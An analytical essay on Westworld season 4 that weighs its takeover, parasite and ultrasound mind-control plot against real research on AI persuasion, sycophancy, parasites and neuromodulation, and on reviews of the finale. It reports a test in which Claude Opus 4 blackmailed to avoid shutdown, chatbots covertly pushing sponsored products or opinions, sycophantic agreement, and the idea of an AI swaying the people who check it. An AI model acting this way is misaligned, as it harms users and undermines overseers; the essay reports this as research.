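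People's chances of survival depend on the kind of takeover. A sudden one by a single AI with no interest in people looks worst, because that AI has a motive to remove them and no one to negotiate with. People have a better chance if several AIs compete and at least one is loyal. In Hale's world, a controlled population remains dangerous after its defeat because whoever seizes the controls can turn it against its rulers, a risk missing from the researchers' scenarios.

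### When models learn from takeover stories

Fiction of this kind may affect AI more directly than its writers intended, because language models learn from text that includes it. *AI 2027* mentions that science-fiction tropes seem to show up in the behaviour of real systems. In a test scenario, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company now thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on surviving. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe training models on stories about AIs behaving admirably, along with documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow. The models then behaved better in tests that looked nothing like the stories. Training on examples close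 to the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. This is good evidence that stories can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about what caused the original blackmail, since a remedy can work without revealing the cause. The research didn't examine *Westworld* specifically, and it measured models rather than viewers, so it cannot show whether the series changed what people think about AI. If the company is right, though, developers have reason to balance stories like this season, in which an android avenges herself on humanity, with stories about AIs that behave well.

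## Could a parasite and a sound make people obey?

Lisa Joy told TheWrap that the writers based the flies on "an actual type of parasite", which spreads from grass to flies and then to humans or, in some cases, cows. She didn't name it, and no well-known parasite fits the whole description. The closest match is the lancet liver fluke, a flatworm that lives in the bile ducts of cattle, sheep and goats. According to *First isolation of Dicrocoelium dendriticum among cattle in some Northern Algerian slaughterhouses*, people can catch it by accidentally swallowing infected ants on plants or fruit, and children do so more often than adults. But its insect host is an ant, not a fly. The fluke changes the ant's behaviour, whereas in a cow or a person it settles in the liver.

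The parasites that cause sleeping sickness fit the rest of Joy's description better. They reach people and cattle through tsetse flies, and in people they can enter the brain and disturb sleep, mood and behaviour. But the flies pick them up by biting infected mammals, not from grass, and the disease makes patients confused and exhausted rather than obedient.

Joy may have had several parasites in mind, or no particular one. The season's showrunner, Alison Schapker, told Zorrilla in *Westworld showrunner unpacks Season 4's creepiest motif* that she now thinks of flies as "little nanobots". In Rotten Tomatoes' *Westworld Cast and Creator Lisa Joy Tease Season 4's 'Parasitic' Threat* (2022), Joy described social media's effect on people's minds during the pandemic as "parasitic". The flies seem to be based at least as much on that idea as on biology.

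### Parasites that control ants

The lancet liver fluke needs to get from an ant into a grazing animal, which would not normally eat ants. A cow or sheep passes the fluke's eggs in its dung, and a land snail eats them. The larvae grow inside the snail, which expels them in balls of slime that ants eat. Most of the larvae wait in the ant's abdomen, but at least one moves into a cluster of nerve cells in its head. The ant then climbs a plant, clamps its jaws onto it and hangs there until an animal swallows the ant or its jaws let go.

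Gasque and Fredensborg (2023), in *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, recorded 1,264 clamped ants over 13 days in a Danish forest and put numbered tags on 172 of them. Temperature mattered more than humidity, sunlight or the time of day. On cool days many ants held on from morning to evening, while on warm days an ant might let go and clamp on again several times. They estimated that each extra degree Celsius made about 11 per cent of the ants let go. Letting go in the heat probably helps the fluke, because cattle and sheep graze in the cooler hours and a hot afternoon in the sun could kill the ant.

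As in Hale's system, an outside signal, in this case cold, switches the infected animal's behaviour on and off. Infected ants also repeat the climb day after day for the rest of the summer, which is a kind of loop. But the cold can only make an ant climb and bite, so nobody can use it to send the ant somewhere else.

Biologists are still working out what the fluke does to the ant's brain. In 2018, *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface* described the mechanisms behind such changes as "almost completely unknown". In *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics*, Li, Goater and Wasmuth (2026) compared the brain chemistry of infected and uninfected ants at four stages of the behaviour. While the infected ants were clamped on, their brains contained nearly three times as much adenosine, a chemical that helps to regulate sleep in insects, as those of uninfected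 ants. After they let go, their levels of serotonin and tyramine, two chemicals that nerve cells use to communicate, were 22 and 16 per cent lower than in uninfected ants. Adenosine is a plausible cause of the ants' stillness, but it could also be a consequence, because hanging motionless for a long time may itself change an ant's brain chemistry.

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which inspired the video game *The Last of Us*, controls ants more drastically and kills them. An infected ant first communicates less with its nestmates, then leaves the nest, climbs a nearby plant and bites down permanently. According to *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in 'zombie' Drosophila*, a stalk grows out of the dead ant days later and drops spores on the ants below.

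In *The First of Us*, Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025) identified the first molecule from this fungus linked to a particular change in behaviour, a small protein that attaches to a channel in nerve cells. When they injected it into healthy ants, the ants spent more time near pads soaked in citronella oil, which normally repels insects. The ants also touched others less with their antennae and gathered in groups less, and some attacked their nestmates. This suggests that the protein dulls the sense of smell, which ants use to recognise each other, and could explain why infected ants drift away from the colony.

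It doesn't explain the climb or the bite. *Genomic comparative analysis of Ophiocordyceps unilateralis sensu lato* lists several suggested causes of the ants' strange behaviour, including chemicals from the fungus and damage to the jaw muscles. If muscle damage locks the jaws, the brain may have little to do with that last step.

Many other parasites, including viruses, fungi and flukes, make insects climb before dying. Their victims include ants, beetles, crickets, caterpillars and flies. Insects probably already have a climbing routine that parasites can trigger, since such different parasites are unlikely to have each produced a new behaviour. *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease* likewise suggests that the fungus uses behaviours that are easy to co-opt. A parasite that works this way can't give its victim a new routine.

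### Toxoplasma in rodents and people

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a better test of whether a parasite could control people, because it lives in mammals' brains and has infected about a third of humanity. It reproduces sexually only in cats, but almost any warm-blooded animal can carry it. Infected rats and mice often lose their fear of cats, which helps the parasite get back into a cat.

Researchers disagree about how specific this effect is. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) found that infected rats approached the smell of cats but reacted normally to the smell of another predator, and concluded that the parasite changes how the brain processes cat odour in particular.

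Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, concluded the opposite from their work in mice, that infection makes the animals generally bolder and cats are one of many dangers they stop avoiding. Infected mice went towards bobcat urine when it was the only smell available, but lost this preference when they could also investigate the smells of a fox and a guinea pig. They were also less afraid of an anaesthetised rat and readily touched an experimenter's hand. Mice with more parasite cysts in their brains behaved more unusually, and the researchers attribute the changes to inflammation.

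Differences between rats and mice might explain part of the conflict. But the review *Latent Toxoplasmosis Effects on Rodents and Humans* (Johnson and Koshy, 2020) shows that even the basic findings vary. Some experiments found no change in fear, memory or movement, and researchers have used different parasite strains, animals and tests.

The evidence in humans is weaker because researchers can't infect people on purpose, so they compare people who have antibodies to the parasite with people who don't. Israel, Merzon and colleagues (2026), in *Health Outcomes Associated with Asymptomatic Toxoplasma gondii Seropositivity in Young Adults*, matched 19,443 Israelis with antibodies to the same number without them and followed their medical records for nearly 13 years on average. Almost all were women, since doctors usually run the test around pregnancy. Those with antibodies had a 22 per cent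 higher rate of motor accidents, an 82 per cent higher rate of suicide attempts and more than twice the rate of alcohol dependence.

They also had more than twice the rate of syphilis and hepatitis C. The parasite may make people take more risks, which expose them to other infections. Or people whose circumstances or habits expose them to one infection may be more likely to get others. The researchers matched the groups for age, ethnic group and neighbourhood wealth, among other things, but not for smoking or drinking, which they thought the infection itself might influence.

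In *Does Toxoplasma gondii infection have a causal impact on human psychopathology?*, Pang, Valente and colleagues (2026) used genetics to test whether infection causes psychiatric problems or only coincides with them. Some inherited variants are associated with having antibodies to the parasite, and people receive these variants more or less at random at conception. If infection caused schizophrenia, for example, the variants should be more common in people with schizophrenia. The researchers found no sign that infection increases risk-taking or the risk of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or addiction. Small effects, or effects limited to one phase of the infection, remain possible. The method also relies on the variants being a good stand-in for infection.

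An earlier study of ordinary people supports the same conclusion. In *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?* (2016), Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues tested 837 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Those with antibodies to the parasite did worse on one of 14 measures of mental performance, which could easily happen by chance. Suicide attempts were slightly more common among them, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers found little evidence of a link with personality, criminal convictions or psychiatric illness.

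The genetic study and the Dunedin results make a large effect on human behaviour unlikely. Even if the parasite fully explains the Israeli figures, they show only a change in how often accidents and illnesses happen. No study suggests that infection makes people obey anyone.

### Sound that acts on chosen nerve cells

Sonogenetics is the closest laboratory technique to Hale's parasite and tower, since it also requires a change inside the brain and a sound from outside. Researchers give selected nerve cells an extra channel, a protein in the cell's surface that opens in response to pressure or heat. Ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear, opens these channels and makes the altered cells fire, but not their unaltered neighbours. Ultrasound alone cannot target particular types of nerve cell, according to *Targeted Mechanogenetics to Modulate Specific Deep Neural Circuits*.

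This first worked through pressure in nematode worms about a millimetre long. *Overview of Therapeutic Ultrasound Applications and Safety Considerations* reports that ultrasound changed how the altered worms moved, but that the channels used in them do not work in mammals. Researchers have found others that do, including a heat-sensitive channel that opens at around 42 °C, a little above normal body temperature. According to *The principles and promising future of sonogenetics for precision medicine*, experimenters have used it to trigger movement by aiming ultrasound at the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement. They have also controlled the movements of freely moving mice through the striatum, a deeper region.

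*Targeted Mechanogenetics* mentions earlier experiments in cultured cells, worms and rodents, including rodent versions of Parkinson's disease and depression, but none in people.

### Ultrasound and human moods

Researchers have tried focused ultrasound on people without altering their nerve cells. They place a device against the head and concentrate weak sound waves on one area of the brain, usually to treat depression or anxiety. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*, a handbook chapter from 2026, describes several of these experiments:

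- In a double-blind test, ultrasound aimed at the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, reduced activity on its left side compared with a sham treatment. Participants then received 15 daily sessions that they knew to be real, and their symptoms eased considerably.
- In another experiment, patients whose depression had resisted treatment received both real and sham ultrasound to a region beneath the front of the brain. Their ratings of sadness improved more after the real treatment.
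- Five patients with similarly stubborn depression had 25 sessions in five days, with the target adjusted to each person's brain. Their depression scores fell by 60 per cent on average, and four of the five responded to treatment.

The sham comparisons are the best evidence, because people often feel better when they expect a treatment to work. A 60 per cent fall is impressive, but five patients are too few to show how much of it came from the ultrasound.

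The broader evidence is also limited. *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders*, a review from February 2026, covers nine studies of depression with a total of 158 patients. Most reported some improvement, but the results varied and only a few had a proper comparison group. The first placebo-controlled trial had 24 university students. *High-intensity focused ultrasound (HIFU) and low-intensity focused ultrasound (LIFU)*, from September 2026, found only five studies of low-intensity ultrasound in psychiatry, with a total of 138 participants.

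Companies that use ultrasound on the brain are mostly trying to read brain activity. Merge Labs, whose founders include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised $252 million. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported in January 2026 that the company's first aim is to detect nerve cell activity using ultrasound, with proteins that strengthen the signal. Mikhail Shapiro, another founder, said that ultrasound could potentially change brain activity as well. The work is at a very early stage. For example, no existing gene therapy could spread the necessary proteins widely enough through an adult brain.

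On its hiring page, Merge Labs describes its approach as connecting with neurons through "molecules instead of electrodes". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as increasing "human ability, agency, and experience". That is the opposite of what Hale wants, though a mission statement cannot determine how other people will use the technology. *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that another company, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery.

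Zhang (2026) reports in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* that systems that both read the brain and act on it are still at the proof-of-concept stage. These systems track blood flow, which lags one or two seconds behind nerve cell activity. Zhang also warns that the safety of long-term exposure is unclear, which would matter greatly to people living under a tower that chimes every day.

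### Four levels of control

Hale's power over people covers several different abilities, and success at one of them does not imply success at the next.

| Level | Example in the season | Nearest real result | Where it has been reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering a movement | A crowd freezes when the tower chimes | Ultrasound moves mice with altered nerve cells | Worms and mice; people, by other methods |
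| Shifting a mood or preference | Hale says one frequency caused joy and harmony | Ultrasound eases sadness in small trials | Rodents and, modestly, people |
| Compelling a chosen act | Hale orders Caleb to aim at Maeve | Light sets off attacks in mice with altered nerve cells | Mice, for a few built-in behaviours |
| Scripting a life | Peter Myers lives out Christina's story | An infected ant repeats its daily climb | No species |

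Doctors can already trigger movements in people without ultrasound. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a hand twitch, but the person knows they did not intend the movement and regains normal control a moment later.

Sound has changed nothing more than mood in humans, and so far it has only made unhappy volunteers feel somewhat better. None of the trials tried to give people a new preference chosen by someone else. Toxoplasma may also act at the level of mood, since infected rodents become bolder, but nobody can choose when the boldness appears or what the animal does with it.

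Researchers have come close to compelling an act in mice. With a technique called optogenetics, they can make one mouse attack another by shining light through an implanted fibre onto altered nerve cells. Mice already know how to attack, so the experimenter only has to start the behaviour. Making a person point a gun at a particular friend is much harder, because the brain has no ready-made routine for it and the person has to recognise the friend, find the gun and understand what it does.

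Hale might avoid this problem by using speech. If the signal only made people willing to obey, their own brains could process and carry out her spoken orders like any ordinary instruction. This is the most plausible reading of her shouted order for a chair. However, it would require a general switch for obedience in the human brain, and nobody has found one. It also wouldn't explain Christina's silent control.

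### Why a city is much harder than a skull

Ultrasound works on the brain at very short range. It travels well through soft tissue but fades quickly in air, and nearly all of it bounces off when it passes from air to skin, so clinicians press the device against the head with a layer of gel. Mineault (2026) notes in *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* that ultrasound also does not easily get through the skull, and that researchers have used it to image human brain activity during surgery and in a patient whose skull implant let the sound through. Treatments can work with less sound reaching the brain than imaging requires, because they only need to deliver some energy to the target rather than form a detailed picture from the echoes.

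The sound that Stubbs hears in New York is low-pitched. Low sounds can carry across a city, but their waves are too long to focus on part of a brain. At 20 hertz, about the lowest pitch that people can hear, a sound wave in air is roughly 17 metres long. At 500,000 hertz, within the range used in the depression studies, a wave in the brain is about three millimetres long, which is short enough to target part of it, but a tower could not send sound at that frequency across a city.

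In the story, the parasite provides the precision, as the added channels do in sonogenetics. A single tone could then freeze a crowd, but to make one man play the piano while others waltz, Hale would need a separate signal for each person and a way to make everyone else ignore it.

Brains also differ too much for one setting to suit everyone. The psychiatric studies aimed at different regions for different conditions, and the team that treated the five patients adjusted the target for each one. Schachtner, Dahill-Fuchel and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial focused ultrasound targeting the default mode network*, screened 247 people for a depression study and enrolled 20, partly because they had to exclude anyone with certain medical or psychiatric histories. A tower would reach the people in its range without any such screening.

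Parasites do not remove these differences. Toxoplasma cysts turn up in different parts of the brain in different mice, as Johnson and Koshy note, even though laboratory mice are far more alike than people are. Temperature was the best predictor of which Danish ants would clamp on, but it alone accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. Hale's difficulty with adults like Caleb is therefore one of the more believable parts of her plan. The parasite's uniform effect on a whole generation of children is harder to believe.

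## How far can AI steer people with words and choices alone?

In season three, Rehoboam steered most of humanity by deciding which opportunities each person would get, without flies or a tower. Real chatbots have a much milder form of this power, because people ask them for facts, arguments and recommendations. A chatbot might change what someone thinks, get them to do something, or end up making their decisions for them. Researchers have studied all three and found that success in changing opinions poorly predicts success in changing actions.

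### Changing opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited almost 77,000 British adults and tested 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

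The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised average agreement by 11.8 points compared with the control group. Conversation was much more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) described similar experiments in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American election of 2024 or the Canadian or Polish election of 2025. The conversations shifted their preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the conversations' effect lasted more than a month. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to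 persuade them, which makes the result more impressive in one way but less like a covert campaign.

The *Science* experiments also had models try eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. Offering a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Larger models did somewhat better, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

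Models were only slightly more persuasive when they knew a participant's initial opinion, reasons and background, gaining less than half a point on average. That counts against the idea behind Rehoboam, that steering people requires a file on each of them, although its files contained far more than the age, party and few sentences of explanation that the models had.

When GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims.

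Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The models still beat them by 4.6 points. Among participants who started out opposed to a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person.

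After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The gap closed completely when the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slow as the debaters' own, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This suggests that the models win mainly by saying more, rather than by finding wording that people cannot resist.

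Most of the effect also wears off. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

### When nobody has to talk about politics

Nearly all of these participants were in paid surveys that gave them a political topic to discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 registered American voters four weeks to get used to it. Then, for eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The researchers told it to raise the subject only where it came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs or money.

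After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 per cent still never saw it mentioned.

By the end of the experiment, the secret campaign had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Another group had a single open conversation with a persuasive chatbot at the end, and it moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers turned one survey question into an imaginary ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the campaign won over about 1 per cent of people and the open conversation about 21 per cent.

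The comparison overstates the effect of the open conversation a little, because participants answered immediately afterwards and some of the effect would have faded. It also covers only one issue. A company less worried about being caught could have its chatbot raise a subject far more often, though its customers might notice and leave. Still, this is the best evidence so far on how a biased chatbot would affect people who mostly ask it about other things, and the effect on this issue was very small.

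### Getting people to act

Signing a petition takes more effort than agreeing with it, and requires a real name. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. A conversation made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

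The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Offering facts about the issue changed minds most but was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while combining all the methods raised it by 23.7.

The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. In many cases, the AI got people to act on an opinion they already held. This is useful to a campaigner, but it is a weaker kind of control than readers might infer from the headline number.

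The effects on charitable giving were also strong but short-lived. In the contest between AI and professional canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When participants got another bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

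Choices between products may be easier to steer, because people often have no firm preference. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books, at random, as sponsored:

- With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, about what chance would produce.
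- With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did.
- With a chatbot that had instructions to promote them, the figure was 61.2 per cent.
- A warning and a clear "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.
- When the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing, 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book, and only about one in seven users reported noticing any bias.

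Participants could swap their book for a dollar. After the researchers told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. A person who picks a novel because a chatbot praised it may well be happy with it. The worry is greater when the best choice for the seller is a bad one for the buyer, and a random selection of books does not test that.

### The dispute over nudges

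In that experiment, the order of the books mattered much less than what the chatbot said about them. Many researchers and governments have hoped for larger effects from presentation alone. A nudge changes how a choice is presented while leaving all the options open. Examples include putting fruit at eye level and enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out.

*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* describes a 2022 analysis in which Stephanie Mertens and her co-authors combined over 440 effects from more than 200 studies of nudges. They concluded that nudging was effective and widely applicable, but acknowledged moderate publication bias, meaning that journals tend to print experiments that worked and researchers tend not to submit the others. This makes the average of published results too high, even if every experiment is honest.

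In a reply titled *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for missing studies and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Any such correction has to estimate what researchers did not publish, so it depends on assumptions about why those results are missing. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disputed the optimistic reading in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, arguing that nudges should not be expected to have large effects everywhere.

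The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of nudges in academic journals with trials by "nudge units", which run such programmes for governments and other organisations. According to *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, the academic trials reported an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the nudge units. Publication bias may explain most of the difference.

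An average of 1.4 points is small, and it combines very different nudges, such as reminder letters and automatic pensions. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts defaults, where something happens unless a person objects, among the stronger types. Their average effect was 0.58 standard deviations, but with only 14 results, the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.17 and 1. Making an option more convenient had an estimated effect twice as large, but that estimate came from only three results and was also compatible with no effect.

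Typical nudges probably have little effect, but a few, especially defaults, can have a considerable one. Even defaults give only limited control, because they work best on people who don't care enough to change them, and anyone else can opt out.

### Letting the chatbot decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or lead the user to act against their own values. They call these patterns disempowerment. The term here applies to individual users, while gradual disempowerment applies to whole societies.

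Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude risked seriously distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually Claude had agreed too eagerly with the user's existing beliefs, including stories of persecution by family members or intelligence agencies, rather than inventing anything. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

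The closest thing to Christina's narratives is what the researchers call complete scripting. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send these messages with little or no change. In about fifty conversations in one group, users came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

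Unlike Peter Myers, these users asked for the script and could stop using it. But they did not always want to stop, and users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when people had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but stayed high when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

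The figures are rough. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over months, and they would have missed anyone who regretted a message without telling Claude. Their classifiers also made mistakes. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the risky patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in who left ratings.

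Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, is common well beyond Claude. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writers to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writers in 51 per cent of cases.

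In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the study's experiments, people also trusted the flattering responses more and were keener to use that model again.

Longer studies suggest this preference could last. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most users who had a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. After a week of asking a chatbot for advice, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) were more comfortable asking it than asking friends or experts.

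People can feel comfortable with an AI adviser without following its advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people chose how to invest a pension and then saw an AI's recommendation. Most of those whose first choice was far from the recommendation still ended far from it, and no version of the advice tested worked detectably better than another.

### What the effects mean for 1,000 people

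An average shift of 12 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved a little and many stayed on the side where they started, so it can't be read as 12 per cent of people changing sides. Yes-or-no results are easier to convert into numbers of people. The table shows how many more people out of 1,000 would do what the persuader wants if the experiments' results held for them.

| What happens to 1,000 people | Compared with | Extra people who go along |
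|---|---|---|
| A chatbot secretly argues about basic income for eight weeks | An ordinary chatbot | About 10 |
| A chatbot openly argues about basic income once | A chat about something else | About 210 |
| A chatbot asks them to sign a petition | A chat about something else | 128 or 197, depending on the experiment |
| A chatbot promotes certain books | A search page that lists them near the top | 388 |
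| A nudge unit changes how they meet a choice | No nudge | About 14 |
| Hale's tower gives an order | No order | All 1,000, if the parasite has taken hold |

The figure of 10 is very uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from 37 more people to 16 fewer, which would mean the campaign backfired. The 210 people all had the conversation because researchers arranged it. If only one in ten would have agreed to it otherwise, and they were as easy to persuade as the rest, the 210 would drop to 21.

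Even 388 people choosing a particular book is far from a scripted life, which requires one choice after another to go as planned. Suppose a script has ten steps and 61.2 per cent of people take each one, as with the book-selling chatbot. If the steps are independent, about 7 people in 1,000 would complete the script (0.612 to the tenth power). The real number might be higher because someone who takes the first step is probably more likely to take the next, or lower because people care more about a career or a marriage than a free e-book.

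The tower can also make people act against their own interests far more directly than anything in these experiments did. Hale can use it to make a pianist injure his hands. The chatbots won over many people who had opposed a policy, but they prompted only small actions, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus.

### Do small effects matter when millions of people use the same system?

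These effects fall short of total control, but they could still swing a vote. If one per cent of 100 million voters, or a million people, all switched from one side to the other, the gap between the sides would change by two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close election. Rare harms also add up. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that risk severely distorting a user's view of reality.

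One company can also change what a chatbot tells everybody at once, whereas thousands of human canvassers or columnists have their own opinions and push in different directions. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok started to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. That was too clumsy to go unnoticed, but a slight preference for some sources over others would be much harder to spot.

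An AI seeking power might not need to persuade the public. In their paper on debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a system with harmful goals could try to influence a few important decisions, including the judgments of the people responsible for checking it. Average effects on British survey participants are weak evidence of how an experienced official would respond to months of excellent advice.

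Rival messages should weaken mass persuasion. Most of the experiments compared a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one, but in an election both sides would have chatbots, and their effects might largely cancel out, though none of these studies tested that. Competition also protects people only if the rivals do not all depend on the same few suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the best models could decide which positions those models will argue for.

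A chatbot can sway people even when they have reason to distrust it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. It raised support by 12.6 points when they saw no label and by 13.1 points when a prominent label said it was an AI, which almost everyone had realised anyway. When the label also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points. So people are more careful once they know what a chatbot is trying to do, but since August 2026 European law has required companies to tell them only that it is a machine.

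People's limited attention is at present the strongest protection against being steered by AI. Velez and colleagues had trouble even getting their chatbot to mention basic income, and most people would rather do other things than debate policy with a chatbot. This protection is much weaker when someone brings a chatbot a problem and wants to be told what to do, because they are already paying attention and often trust it.

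But much of that trust seems to depend on agreement. A sycophantic chatbot pushes users further in the direction they were already leaning, which can damage their judgment and relationships without making them serve anyone else's plan. A company or an AI trying to lead users somewhere else would have to contradict them, and might lose their trust. Steering them would be easier on questions where they have no firm opinion, such as which book to read next.

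## Was the ending widely judged unpersuasive, and why?

Most critics who reviewed the last episode, "Que Será, Será", liked at least a good part of it, so the common view that the ending failed to persuade is too simple. But admirers and detractors shared several complaints, mainly that the writers wasted important characters and rushed the end of the world. HBO then cancelled the series, though its creators had planned one more season.

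### The season's scores

Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 4* gives the season 75 per cent, the share of its 57 reviews that were favourable. In an earlier count, 74 per cent of 58 reviews were favourable, but the average mark was only 5.9 out of 10, which suggests that much of the approval was lukewarm. Metacritic gave the season a weighted average of 64 out of 100, based on 18 critics.

Neither score specifically measures opinion of the ending, because critics often review a season when it starts, using episodes the network sends in advance. Three of the six reviews that Rotten Tomatoes displays date from July 2022, before the fifth episode aired. The other three differ sharply. Cultured Vultures gave the season 2 out of 10 and complained that it ended "on an unsatisfying note". The Blu Spot gave it 2.5 out of 5 and said an abrupt shift ruined the second half, while But Why Tho? gave it 8.5 out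 of 10.

The audience score is a little lower, at 69 per cent from more than 1,000 ratings. It also covers the whole season and is probably inflated, because people who lost interest in season two or three are less likely to have rated season four. One user who calls the season "a rather incomprehensible mess" admits to giving up before the last episode.

### Reviews of the finale

Reviews of the last episode alone are better evidence. TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Delivers an Emotional, Mostly Satisfying Season 4 Finale (RECAP)* gave it four stars out of five. The reviewer was satisfied with the answers about Christina and thought Hale's story ended fittingly. The Cosmic Circus' *‘Westworld’ Season 4 Finale a Violent, Emotional, Full Circle Trip* found the episode oddly paced but thought the conclusion worked. The Escapist called it "refreshingly ambitious" and a stronger finale than the season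 deserved. SpoilerTV's *Graveyard of Stories* thought Hale's change of heart felt soft at first but was "ultimately brilliant".

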